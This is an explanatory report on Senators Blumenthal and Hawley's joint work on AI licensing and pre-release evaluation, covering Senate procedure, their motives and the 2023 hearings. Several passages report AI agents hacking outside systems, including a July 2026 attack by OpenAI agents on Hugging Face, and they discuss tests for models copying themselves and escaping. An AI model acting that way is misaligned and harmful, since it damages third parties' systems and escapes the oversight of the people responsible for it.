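# The Blumenthal–Hawley Senate partnership on AI licensing and risk evaluation, 2023 to 2025

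## The two senators, their committees and the path a Senate bill must take

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, are United States senators who have worked together since 2023 on federal rules for artificial intelligence (AI). They have made two main proposals. The first, the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" of September 2023 (the 2023 framework), is a one-page outline for legislation that would require companies developing powerful AI models to get a license from an independent federal body. The second, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (the Evaluation Act), is a bill that would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing their most advanced systems. Neither has become law. The Evaluation Act was still before the Senate in early December 2026 and will expire when the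 current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

"A Congress" here means a two-year term of the legislature. The 118th Congress ran from January 2023 to January 2025, with a Democratic majority in the Senate. The 119th began in January 2025 with a Republican majority.

### The senators and their posts

Blumenthal entered the Senate in January 2011 and is in his third term. For the previous twenty years he was Connecticut's attorney general, the official who brings lawsuits on the state's behalf. His office lists among his achievements there a multibillion-dollar tobacco settlement for Connecticut and agreements in which social networking sites promised all 50 states to protect children better. In the Senate he chaired the Commerce Committee's consumer protection subcommittee, where he led hearings on Facebook, Google, Twitter and TikTok.

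Hawley was Missouri's attorney general in 2017 and 2018, was elected to the Senate in 2018 and was re-elected in 2024 for a term ending in January 2031, according to LegiList's directory entry *Josh Hawley*. He is a social conservative and an economic populist who sides with workers and consumers against large companies more often than most of his party does. His office's list of 2025 achievements, *2025 RECAP*, includes bills to set a $15 federal minimum wage, cap credit card interest at 10 percent and defund Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. His office also credits him with standing up to "Big Tech and Wall Street" in *Senator Josh Hawley Bio*.

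In 2023 and 2024 the two senators led the same panel, the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, identified Blumenthal as its chair and Hawley as its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The subcommittee held its first AI hearing, which the Senate published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), on May 16, 2023. The witnesses included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as the law firm Bradley noted in *U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Historic Hearing on AI Regulation* (2023). By mid-September the subcommittee had held two more AI hearings.

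That arrangement ended when Democrats lost the majority, because the majority party chairs every committee. Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee chairs the subcommittee in the 119th Congress, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota is the ranking Democrat. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* lists Hawley and Blumenthal as ordinary members. *Senate Standing committee*, a roster on the legislative tracking site POPVOX, shows the same leadership in mid-2026.

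Both senators kept other posts from which they could take up AI. Hawley chairs Judiciary's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, on which Blumenthal also sits. Hawley also chairs a Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee whose formal subjects are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On September 30, 2026, he used it for a hearing on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked into outside systems. At that hearing, Blumenthal urged support for the Evaluation Act, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Blumenthal is the ranking member of the Veterans' Affairs Committee and of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, according to his office's *Committee Assignments*.

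### From introduction to law

A senator introduces a bill by handing its text to the clerks on the Senate floor. The bill receives the next number for that Congress, and other senators may sign on as cosponsors. Hawley introduced the Evaluation Act for himself and Blumenthal on September 29, 2025, and it became S. 2938. The 2023 framework was never introduced. It was a statement of principles without statutory text, so the Senate had nothing to amend or vote on.

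The Senate then refers nearly every bill to a single committee, the one that handles the bill's main subject, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. S. 2938 went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Congress's record of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has chaired that committee since January 2025. Blackburn and Klobuchar are members, but the bill's sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, are not, according to the roster in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Designated Chairman of Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*.

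A committee receives far more bills than it can consider, and the chair decides which ones get attention. The chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify and senators question them. A bill can advance without a hearing, and committees also hold hearings when there is no bill to consider, as in May 2023, when the senators were asking what AI regulation should look like in general.

The key step is the markup, a meeting at which committee members propose and vote on amendments, then decide by majority vote whether to recommend the bill to the full Senate, which is called reporting it. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. Only a full committee can report a bill, so even in 2023 the subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led could draw attention to AI and question executives about it, but could not send a bill to the Senate floor by itself.

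When a committee reports a bill, it goes onto the Senate's calendar, a list of measures eligible for debate, many of which are never debated. By custom, the majority leader proposes what the Senate takes up. John Thune of South Dakota was majority leader in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A senator can use a procedure known as Rule XIV to put a new bill on the calendar without going through a committee, but the majority leader would still need to bring it up.

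A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but on most questions a simple majority cannot end debate. Opponents can therefore filibuster, delaying the final vote by continuing to talk or by threatening to. Senators can limit debate through a cloture vote, which takes three-fifths of all senators, usually 60 of the 100. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor*, the cloture vote normally comes two days of session after senators file for it, and up to 30 more hours of consideration may follow. Opponents can force the Senate to go through this process twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

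Neither party held the 60 seats needed to end a filibuster in the 118th or the 119th Congress, so a contested bill needed votes from both. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, called bipartisanship a crucial first step for that reason. One sponsor from each party makes a bill formally bipartisan, but it still needs 58 more votes. A filibuster also takes time, so a majority leader with a crowded schedule will usually prefer a bill that already has 60 votes.

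The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent. A senator asks on the floor that the Senate pass a bill, the presiding officer asks for objections, and if there are none, the bill passes within minutes and without a recorded vote. Such a request can even pull a bill out of a committee that has not acted on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor*. Party staff usually check for objections beforehand through email alerts known as the "hotline", and a senator who warns the leadership of an objection has placed a "hold" on the bill. A single objection stops the request, but the bill stays where it was and can still pass through the ordinary steps.

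After the Senate passes a bill, the House of Representatives must approve the same text. The majority party's leaders control the agenda much more firmly in the House than in the Senate. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires approval by two-thirds of those voting. Or they can set special terms for the bill and pass it by simple majority. If the House changes the text, the two chambers trade versions or appoint a joint committee to negotiate a common text.

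The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law without a signature, except in some cases when Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so Congress typically has to accommodate a president's objections while writing the bill.

A bill must complete all of these steps within one Congress, or it expires (Library of Congress, 2020). The last chance for S. 2938 is the "lame duck" session, which *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress* (Beth and Tollestrup, 2014) defines as any meeting of Congress between the November election and January 3. The sponsors, who will both still be in office, may introduce the same text again in the new Congress, but it would get a new number and start over at referral.

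### Terms used in the proposals

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. The set of models that qualify changes as newer ones overtake older ones, which makes the term hard to write into a statute.

*Licensing* means that a company needs a government permit to build or release a product, and the government can refuse or withdraw that permit. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have needed one to work on a model like GPT-4, the example in WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023).

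*Pre-deployment evaluation* means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before its release. A tester might, for instance, give the model access to a copy of a hospital's computer network and see whether it can break in. Evaluation can be one condition of a license, as it was in the 2023 framework, or a legal duty without a license, as it would be under the Evaluation Act. Developers would have to submit information to the federal program and could not deploy a system until they had complied, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

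*Liability* is legal responsibility for harm, usually an obligation to pay the person harmed. At the September 2026 hearing, Hawley gave the example of a company that recklessly builds an AI agent which then shuts down a bank. He said the company should be liable, as the maker of any other product would be. Courts generally impose liability after harm has occurred, whereas licensing and evaluation are meant to prevent it.

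Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue its author, but generally not Facebook. This rule fits chatbots badly because the company's own product composes the answers. The two senators wrote a bill to address this in 2023.

### Timeline

- **May 16, 2023:** The Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law holds its first hearing on AI, with Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as ranking member.
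- **June 14, 2023:** Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act.
- **July 25, 2023:** The subcommittee holds its second AI hearing.
- **September 8, 2023:** The two senators release the 2023 framework.
- **September 12, 2023:** The subcommittee holds its third AI hearing, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) had announced together with the framework.
- **January 3, 2025:** The 118th Congress ends, and the 119th begins with a Republican majority in the Senate.
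- **January 9, 2025:** Senate Republicans confirm Cruz as chairman of the Commerce Committee, a date that comes from Vantuono, in *Cruz Cruises to Commerce Committee Chairmanship*.
- **July 2025:** Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill to protect content creators from AI, as Axios reported.
- **September 29, 2025:** Hawley introduces the Evaluation Act, with Blumenthal as cosponsor.
- **October 28, 2025:** Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors.
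- **September 15, 2026:** Axios reports on a letter in which the two press congressional leaders for a vote on the Evaluation Act.

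## Why a Democrat and a populist Republican worked together

Hawley and Blumenthal disagree on most issues that divide their parties, but several things may explain their agreement on AI. Both had been state attorneys general and had worked on earlier social media bills, they led a Senate subcommittee together, and each stood to gain support among his own voters. The subcommittee explanation is the easiest to test, because the two kept introducing AI bills together after they stopped leading it in January 2025.

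### Two former attorneys general

As Connecticut's attorney general, Blumenthal investigated and sued technology companies for more than a decade. In 1998 he was one of 20 state attorneys general who joined the Justice Department in suing Microsoft. They accused the company of illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems and seeking another in web browsers, and the government won.

Blumenthal next pressed social networks over children's safety. He and Roy Cooper, then North Carolina's attorney general, led the states in nearly two years of talks with MySpace. In the resulting 2008 agreement, which 49 states signed, MySpace promised to set up a group to develop ways of checking users' ages and identities, according to the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *ISTTF Final Report Appendix A Joint Statement*. The Washington Times (2008) reported that Facebook agreed in May of that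 year to more than 40 safeguards, including a ban on convicted sex offenders and limits on older users' searches for people under 18. Blumenthal also promoted a bipartisan Connecticut bill on age checks, according to Computerwoche's *US state lawmakers want sites to verify user ages*. The GUARD Act, which he and Hawley introduced in 2025, would require age checks for chatbots.

In June 2010 Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, opened a multistate investigation of Google, whose Street View cars had collected data from home and business wireless networks while photographing streets. In his office's *Attorney General To Lead Multistate Investigation Of Google's Unauthorized Collection Of Data* (2010), he demanded to know who had inserted the code responsible and why Google had saved data it said it had collected by accident. Under his successor, George Jepsen, Google settled with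 38 states and the District of Columbia for $7 million and agreed to destroy the data and train its employees in privacy, according to the same office's *Attorney General Announces $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Google*.

Hawley's record as attorney general is shorter because he held the office for two years. In November 2017 he subpoenaed Google to find out what it did with users' information, whether it copied material from competitors' websites and whether it manipulated search results, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Missouri attorney general investigating Google*. In April 2018 he demanded records from Facebook about the user data that had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The demand also covered data that Facebook had shared with political campaigns, and it named Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, according to Newsday's *Missouri attorney general demands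 info from Facebook on data*. Hawley also investigated the ride-hailing company Uber and the credit bureau Equifax.

That August, Hawley said he was the only attorney general in America holding big technology companies to account. Jacobson (2018), in *Is Josh Hawley the only state AG going after tech giants?*, rated the claim "Mostly False". More than 40 attorneys general from both parties, including Hawley, had signed a joint letter to Facebook, and two states, Washington and Mississippi, had sued Google. However, Jacobson found Hawley's investigations unusually broad.

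Many state attorneys general from both parties did similar work, which weakens the idea that the job alone brought the two senators together. John Cornyn, a Republican and former attorney general of Texas, sat on the subcommittee in 2023, according to the roster published with the July hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023), but he did not join that year's framework.

Their earlier work as state attorneys general helps explain the rules they proposed. At a 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "a deep and abiding affection" for the enforcement powers of state attorneys general, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The 2023 framework, in the copy from Richard Blumenthal's Senate office, raised the possibility of letting those officials enforce the rules alongside the new federal body. At another hearing, in September 2024, Blumenthal called enforcement "absolutely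 key" and said he thought Hawley felt the same way, Tech Policy Press recorded. The two senators wanted several enforcers, including private citizens who could sue, while senators without that background often prefer voluntary standards or enforcement by a single federal agency.

### Social media, and a subcommittee they later lost

Blumenthal and Hawley had worked together before AI became a major subject in Congress. In March 2020, they and two other senators introduced the EARN IT Act, a bill to narrow Section 230 so that online platforms could face lawsuits over child sexual abuse material. The full Senate never voted on it.

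Both senators thought Congress had waited too long to regulate social media. Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by saying that Congress had missed its chance with social media and should not do so again with AI. Three weeks later Hawley told Axios' *Scoop* (2023) that he expected the same to happen with AI, with rich and powerful corporations uniting against new rules. He was also skeptical of Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, under whom no social media legislation had passed. Hawley promised "significant, bipartisan action from the two of us soon", and a week later they introduced their bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230.

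This history helps explain the bills on Section 230 and on chatbots for minors, which apply an old argument to a new product. It is less useful for explaining licensing or the testing of models for dangerous abilities before release, because nothing in the senators' social media work resembled either.

Those ideas emerged while the two led the Judiciary subcommittee, a position that gave them shared staff, a hearing schedule and the power to choose witnesses. By September 2024 they had scheduled their sixth AI hearing of that Congress, with a former OpenAI researcher among the witnesses, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's Senate office. They also presented the work as joint. Hawley was formally the ranking member, but his Senate office described him as a co-chair in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing,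 Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023).

Blumenthal and Hawley kept working together after Blackburn and Klobuchar took over the subcommittee in 2025, which suggests that the partnership did not depend on it. The pair introduced three AI bills between July and October of that year. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, joined them on the last, the GUARD Act (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025). Blumenthal and Hawley were still writing to congressional leaders together in September 2026.

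Blumenthal had chaired the hearings in 2023, but Hawley, now in the majority, became the lead sponsor of the Evaluation Act. Hawley also led a subcommittee on crime, where he demanded documents from Meta over its chatbots' "sensual" conversations with children, according to UnHerd (2025). Blumenthal is a member of that panel too, so the two kept at least one institutional tie. Still, the joint chairmanship seems to explain where their AI proposals took shape more than why they kept working together.

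### What each had to gain

Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) described Hawley as a potential 2028 presidential candidate who was urging other Republicans to see the political advantage in being more skeptical of AI. He said the party should rally around two issues, the effect of data centers on electricity bills and the harm that chatbots do to children.

Hawley's favorite example is Festus, a small river city in Missouri. The city council approved a $6 billion data center after residents asked questions for hours about power, water and land values. Voters soon removed every council member who was up for re-election, Hawley (2026) recounted in *Hawley Op-Ed*. Organized labor is another receptive audience. In June 2026 Hawley told the national convention of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, that "AI cheerleaders" wanted to replace every job they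 could with an algorithm. The union's spokesperson reported "rousing applause", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

Blumenthal's gain is easier to infer than to document. He built his career on suing companies on behalf of consumers. *Consumer Protection*, from his Senate office's early website, presented his work in the Senate as a continuation of the Google and tobacco cases. AI bills add to this reputation, which Connecticut voters have rewarded since 1990. A Republican partner also gives a minority-party senator a better chance of being heard.

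Suspicion about the two senators' motives began before their partnership. Hawley was running for the Senate when he began investigating Google and Facebook, and when reporters asked whether the campaign had influenced him, he denied it. In 2010, Blumenthal was the Democratic nominee for the Senate when he announced that 37 states had joined his Google investigation, as Consumer Watchdog's *Multi-State Probe Into Google WiFi Incident Announced* mentioned.

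Yet neither senator faced an election before 2028 when they introduced the Evaluation Act. Hawley's position also hurts him within his party. On the day Hawley gave his best-known speech against the AI industry, President Donald Trump sat next to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at an event nearby, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Political gain may explain why Hawley talks about AI so often, and why he talks most about jobs, bills and children. It explains less well why he backed a bill on testing frontier models, a subject few voters had raised with him. In a February 2026 interview with the magazine Compact, he said that people in Missouri asked about job loss, data centers and their children.

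### Hawley on workers and power, Blumenthal on unsafe products

Hawley gave his fullest account of his reasons in a speech on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting of nationalist conservatives in Washington. He attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. He argued that this belief drives the leaders of the AI industry more than money does.

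The argument has two parts, the first of which concerns the worth of ordinary people. Hawley quoted Julian Huxley, a British biologist and eugenicist who promoted transhumanism in the 1950s, as saying that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took this to mean that a small elite would direct human evolution. He said that farmers, assembly-line workers and builders make their living with their bodies, so a movement to leave the body behind has no place for them.

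The second part concerns liberty. Hawley said that smartphones, social media and recommendation algorithms had each transferred power from the public to technology companies, and that AI would transfer more. He predicted that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work, that robots would take factory jobs, and that the technology's owners would grow even more powerful. He also predicted a caste system in which genetically modified people would rule over everyone else.

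He then made proposals that were more practical than the diagnosis:

- Congress should reserve most jobs for humans. Only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents.
- People should own the data they create, with a right to sue companies that use it, and Congress should repeal Section 230 entirely.
- Companies should have to report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and should face strict technical standards for chatbots that children use.
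- The federal government should inspect all frontier AI systems.
- States should remain free to regulate AI while Congress works out its own rules.

He devoted one sentence of the speech to inspection, and said its purpose was to understand "what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". He introduced the Evaluation Act 25 days later.

Hawley had been making this argument about concentrated corporate power for years before he applied it to AI. *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference*, from 2019, describes a divide between cosmopolitan elites and the "great American middle". His 2021 book, *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, compares the largest technology companies to the industrial monopolies of the late nineteenth century and calls for breaking them up.

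Hawley told Compact that his Christian faith was "pretty central" to his thinking on AI, and that he judged any technology by its effect on individual dignity, on labor and on the poor. He said that meeting parents whose children had harmed themselves after using chatbots had convinced him that Congress must act, according to Axios.

Hawley's opposition to government by experts fits poorly with the 2023 framework. In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, a May 2026 essay in First Things, he rejected the idea that experts should run a complex economy on the public's behalf, an idea he traced to reformers of a century ago. "A country governed by experts is not self-governing," he wrote. An independent body that licenses AI models would give experts considerable power. The Evaluation Act is somewhat easier to square with his view, because the Department of Energy would report to Congress each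 year and recommend how to oversee AI, leaving elected members to decide.

Blumenthal talks about AI as a product that companies have put on sale without making it safe, and rarely mentions civilization or the human soul. When he and Hawley released the 2023 framework, he said he had personally seen how impersonations and fraudulent photographs could mislead people. News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023) reported that he promised "real protection" against AI's dangers. At the hearings he also raised foreign interference in elections and called for labels on AI-generated content. He has been more willing than Hawley to mention AI's benefits.

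Hawley worries mostly about who will hold power, and Blumenthal about whether the product is safe. Both concerns support requiring companies to disclose what they are building, let the government examine it, and answer in court for the harm it does. The two senators could therefore agree on a bill without settling whether the deeper problem is oligarchy or carelessness.

Josh Hawley's Senate office announced the Evaluation Act in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), which has something for each man's supporters. The title echoes Trump's "America First" slogan. In his statement, Hawley attacks "Big Tech companies" and warns Congress against putting AI ahead of national security, civil liberties and labor protections. Blumenthal accuses AI companies of having "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lack basic testing.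 Both men mention labor and civil liberties, where populist conservatives and liberal Democrats have the most in common.

Neither statement mentions loss of control, but a memo that the senators' offices gave to Axios does, along with foreign adversaries using AI as a weapon. The bill's opening passage lists national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets as at risk. A member of Congress who cares about any one of these has a reason to support the bill.

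### Hawley's other Democratic partners

Hawley has written bills with several Democrats besides Blumenthal. The day after introducing the Evaluation Act, he joined Dick Durbin of Illinois on a bill to make AI companies liable for defective products. He worked with Mark Warner of Virginia on a bill on reporting AI-related layoffs, and Warner and Chris Murphy of Connecticut joined the GUARD Act. Outside AI, Hawley and Cory Booker of New Jersey have promoted a bill to stop employers from dragging out negotiations with new unions. The House passed that bill in June 2026, according to Axios.

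All of these bills would restrain companies on behalf of workers, consumers or children. Hawley's bill to cut American AI developers' ties with China has a different purpose, and the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists him as the bill's only sponsor. Hawley seems to find Democratic partners mainly where his economic populism overlaps with their views. Blumenthal has other Republican partners, most prominently Blackburn, with whom he wrote the Kids Online Safety Act.

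Hawley has worked with other Democrats on AI, but his partnership with Blumenthal has lasted longer and covered more ground. It produced the only two of his AI proposals that would put a federal check on advanced models before release. His bills with Durbin and Warner deal with harm or job losses that have already happened, and the GUARD Act covers one kind of product and one group of users. Three years of hearings and joint drafting probably made it easier for the two senators to take on the more technical subject of pre-release checks, though either might have found another partner for it.

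### Is Hawley worried about AI, or about the companies that make it?

Some critics doubt that Hawley's real concern is AI risk. James Pethokoukis, a writer who favors faster technological growth, read the 2025 speech as an attack on technology itself. In *Luddites Lament*, published in Faster, Please!, he said the speech presented AI as mostly a plot by Silicon Valley elites against working people. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* that Hawley's fear of imminent job losses was overblown and that his bills would slow American companies.

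The Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many users consider AI a threat to human survival, carried the text of the speech. One commenter wrote that Hawley might be less attuned to that threat than the forum's typical reader, but was a useful ally because he resisted the industry's lobbyists.

Hawley's ranking of the dangers supports this reading. When Compact asked him about the greatest risks from AI, he said that others in the room knew far more about the technical and national security risks, and put the replacement of workers first. In his June 2026 op-ed he discussed jobs, data centers and safety, and under safety he wrote about chatbots and children. He wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "not the boardroom or the battlefield" but "your child's bedroom". He urged the Senate to pass the GUARD Act and did not mention testing frontier models.

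Hawley's bills and investigations suggest that he wanted to do more than punish technology companies, which he could have done through antitrust, liability and taxes alone. The Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy collect data on loss of control and study whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of humans. In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, Hawley called the Evaluation Act "pretty modest" and said the country needed to track national security risks. He described those risks as "a big one" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

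Hawley's attention to loss of control became much more visible in September 2026, when he opened an investigation into a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*). According to Solender, he and Blumenthal wrote in their joint letter that month that such incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

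The timing gives skeptics some support, because current and former employees of AI companies had just alarmed the public about the technology. But Hawley had addressed the risk of losing control of AI in a bill a year earlier, when doing so offered him little political reward. The charge that he opposes technology in general is even weaker, because he has called AI a tool that can do good or harm, and he supports technology that helps truck drivers while opposing technology that replaces them.

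In Hawley's writing, distrust of the companies is also hard to separate from concern about their systems. His 16-question letter to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack referred to AI models "going rogue", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). In the letter, Hawley also faulted OpenAI for the test that set off the attack and for failing to contain the damage.

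## How the 2023 hearings produced a proposal

The Judiciary subcommittee heard nine witnesses on AI in three hearings between May and September 2023, five from companies and four from universities. Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework on September 8, four days before the last hearing. Only the first two hearings could have shaped the framework, which was already finished when witnesses responded to it at the third.

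### May 16: a license or rules for uses

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a recorded statement in an AI clone of his voice. ChatGPT had written the statement, and software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, according to the U.S. Senate transcript.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested licensing in his opening statement and gave details when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Outside experts would audit the results.

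Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which AI models the law should cover. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to build a model, though the threshold would have to change as methods improved. The Evaluation Act of 2025 would use this measure. Altman preferred a test of what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Under either approach, he wanted lighter rules for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects.

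Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that the government could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing anyone. Altman agreed, and said he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area, rather than for what models could do in 2023.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Her approach, which she called "precision regulation", would apply the strictest rules to the riskiest uses. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and would test high-risk systems for bias. She said the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, took a similar approach. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her, she said she did not think the country needed a new agency, because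 existing regulators could act in their own fields. She allowed that some tools might need a license. She later told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could also imagine a specialized agency.

The main difficulty with IBM's approach, which Hirono raised, is that the same chatbot can write a joke or a fraudulent election notice. A regulator that looks only at uses has to anticipate them, and a general-purpose model has too many to list. Licensing the model avoids that problem but requires someone to decide which models are dangerous enough to need a license.

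Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the industry's methods, wanted AI reviewed much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. A developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to 100 million people, and a regulator could withdraw the product later. Marcus favored a Cabinet-level department and an international body, but warned that badly designed rules could shut out small companies while changing little else.

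Hawley asked most about elections. He cited a paper in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere found that a language model fed the news that a group consumed could predict the group's survey answers. He asked whether campaigns, companies or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. Altman called manipulation one of his greatest concerns. Near the end, Hawley listed the harms he had heard about, beginning with lost jobs, and told Montgomery that IBM might lay off 7,800 people because of AI. Blumenthal had already called mass unemployment his "biggest nightmare".

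Neither senator endorsed licensing that day. Hawley said regulated industries usually end up controlling the agencies that oversee them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow, and when Hawley asked whether they would be slower than Congress, he said that in some ways they would, because litigation can take a decade or more. Blumenthal was more open to an agency, but he warned that companies would "run circles around" one that lacked money and scientists. The first bill to follow, in June, dealt with lawsuits rather than licensing.

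Blumenthal compared AI with social media, where he blamed Congress's delay for online predators and harmful content aimed at children. Altman thought the comparison could mislead, since a chatbot answers one user at a time and its output spreads only when people post it elsewhere. That is a fair point about how to write the rules, but it does not weaken Blumenthal's argument against delay.

### July 25: forecasts with dates

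By the second hearing Blumenthal had decided that the country needed a regulatory agency, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. He wanted it to do more than enforce rules, and to pay for research on ways to stop an AI system that had escaped human control. He then read out a list of possible measures:

- licenses for companies doing high-risk AI development
- testing and audits by the new agency or another independent party
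- legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare
- labels on AI-generated content, disclosure when AI is in use, and access to data for researchers

Blumenthal had read the witnesses' written testimony, but he presented this list before any of them spoke and said it built on the earlier hearing. Much of the 2023 framework therefore existed in outline by July.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most specific warning. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the steps require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and the models of 2023 could supply some of it, though unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, and he asked Congress to plan for 2025 or 2026. He thought risks from truly autonomous systems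 would take longer, though perhaps not much longer.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern AI, said that human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away, and that he was most worried it could take only five years. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, gave no date but said that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon. In written testimony published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he said he studies how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

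Amodei's forecast has held up fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, though this is weaker than showing that a model could supply every step. His looser forecast about autonomy also looks reasonable after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three years after the hearing. Bengio's five-year timeframe runs until 2028.

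The witnesses agreed that AI models should be tested but not on who should test them. Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outside parties and government security experts. He had no preference between a new agency and existing ones, as long as the government moved quickly. He also warned that the tests were immature and that an agency unable to measure the dangers would become a rubber stamp, so he asked Congress to fund research on measurement, including at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

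Bengio and Russell both wanted a single agency. Bengio argued that Congress could not foresee every rule it would need, and that one agency could represent the United States in talks with other countries. He wanted licenses for the people and organizations that build powerful systems, and estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a "rogue AI" by a factor of 100. He did not explain at the hearing how he calculated that figure.

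Russell proposed two further safeguards. A system would have to shut down if it broke into other computers or copied itself, and regulators would force companies to withdraw products that broke certain rules. By his estimate, investors were putting $10 billion a month into AGI startups, far more than any government could spend on safety research. He thought the threat of withdrawal would make companies spend their own money on understanding how their products worked.

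Hawley spent much of his time asking who owned and supplied the AI industry. He got Amodei to confirm that Google had invested in Anthropic, with a stake of roughly 10 percent or more. He then asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where a large share of advanced chips are made, would do to AI production. Russell said the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble". Hawley also read from a Wall Street Journal article about Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour.

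Blumenthal himself suggested that AI companies should have to report alarming discoveries, as airlines have to report accidents and near-failures to the government. He said AI companies had no duty to tell anyone about such discoveries, and all three witnesses agreed that they should have one.

### September 12: reactions to the framework

The third hearing took place one day before the first of Senator Schumer's closed forums on AI, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Oversight of AI* (2023). Hawley thanked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, for answering questions in public. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Smith strongly supported the new framework. He backed an independent agency and licenses for both advanced models and high-risk uses, comparing them to a driver's license. But he did not think one agency could handle everything. He said the FDA, for example, should keep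 approving drugs and learn to assess the AI used in making them.

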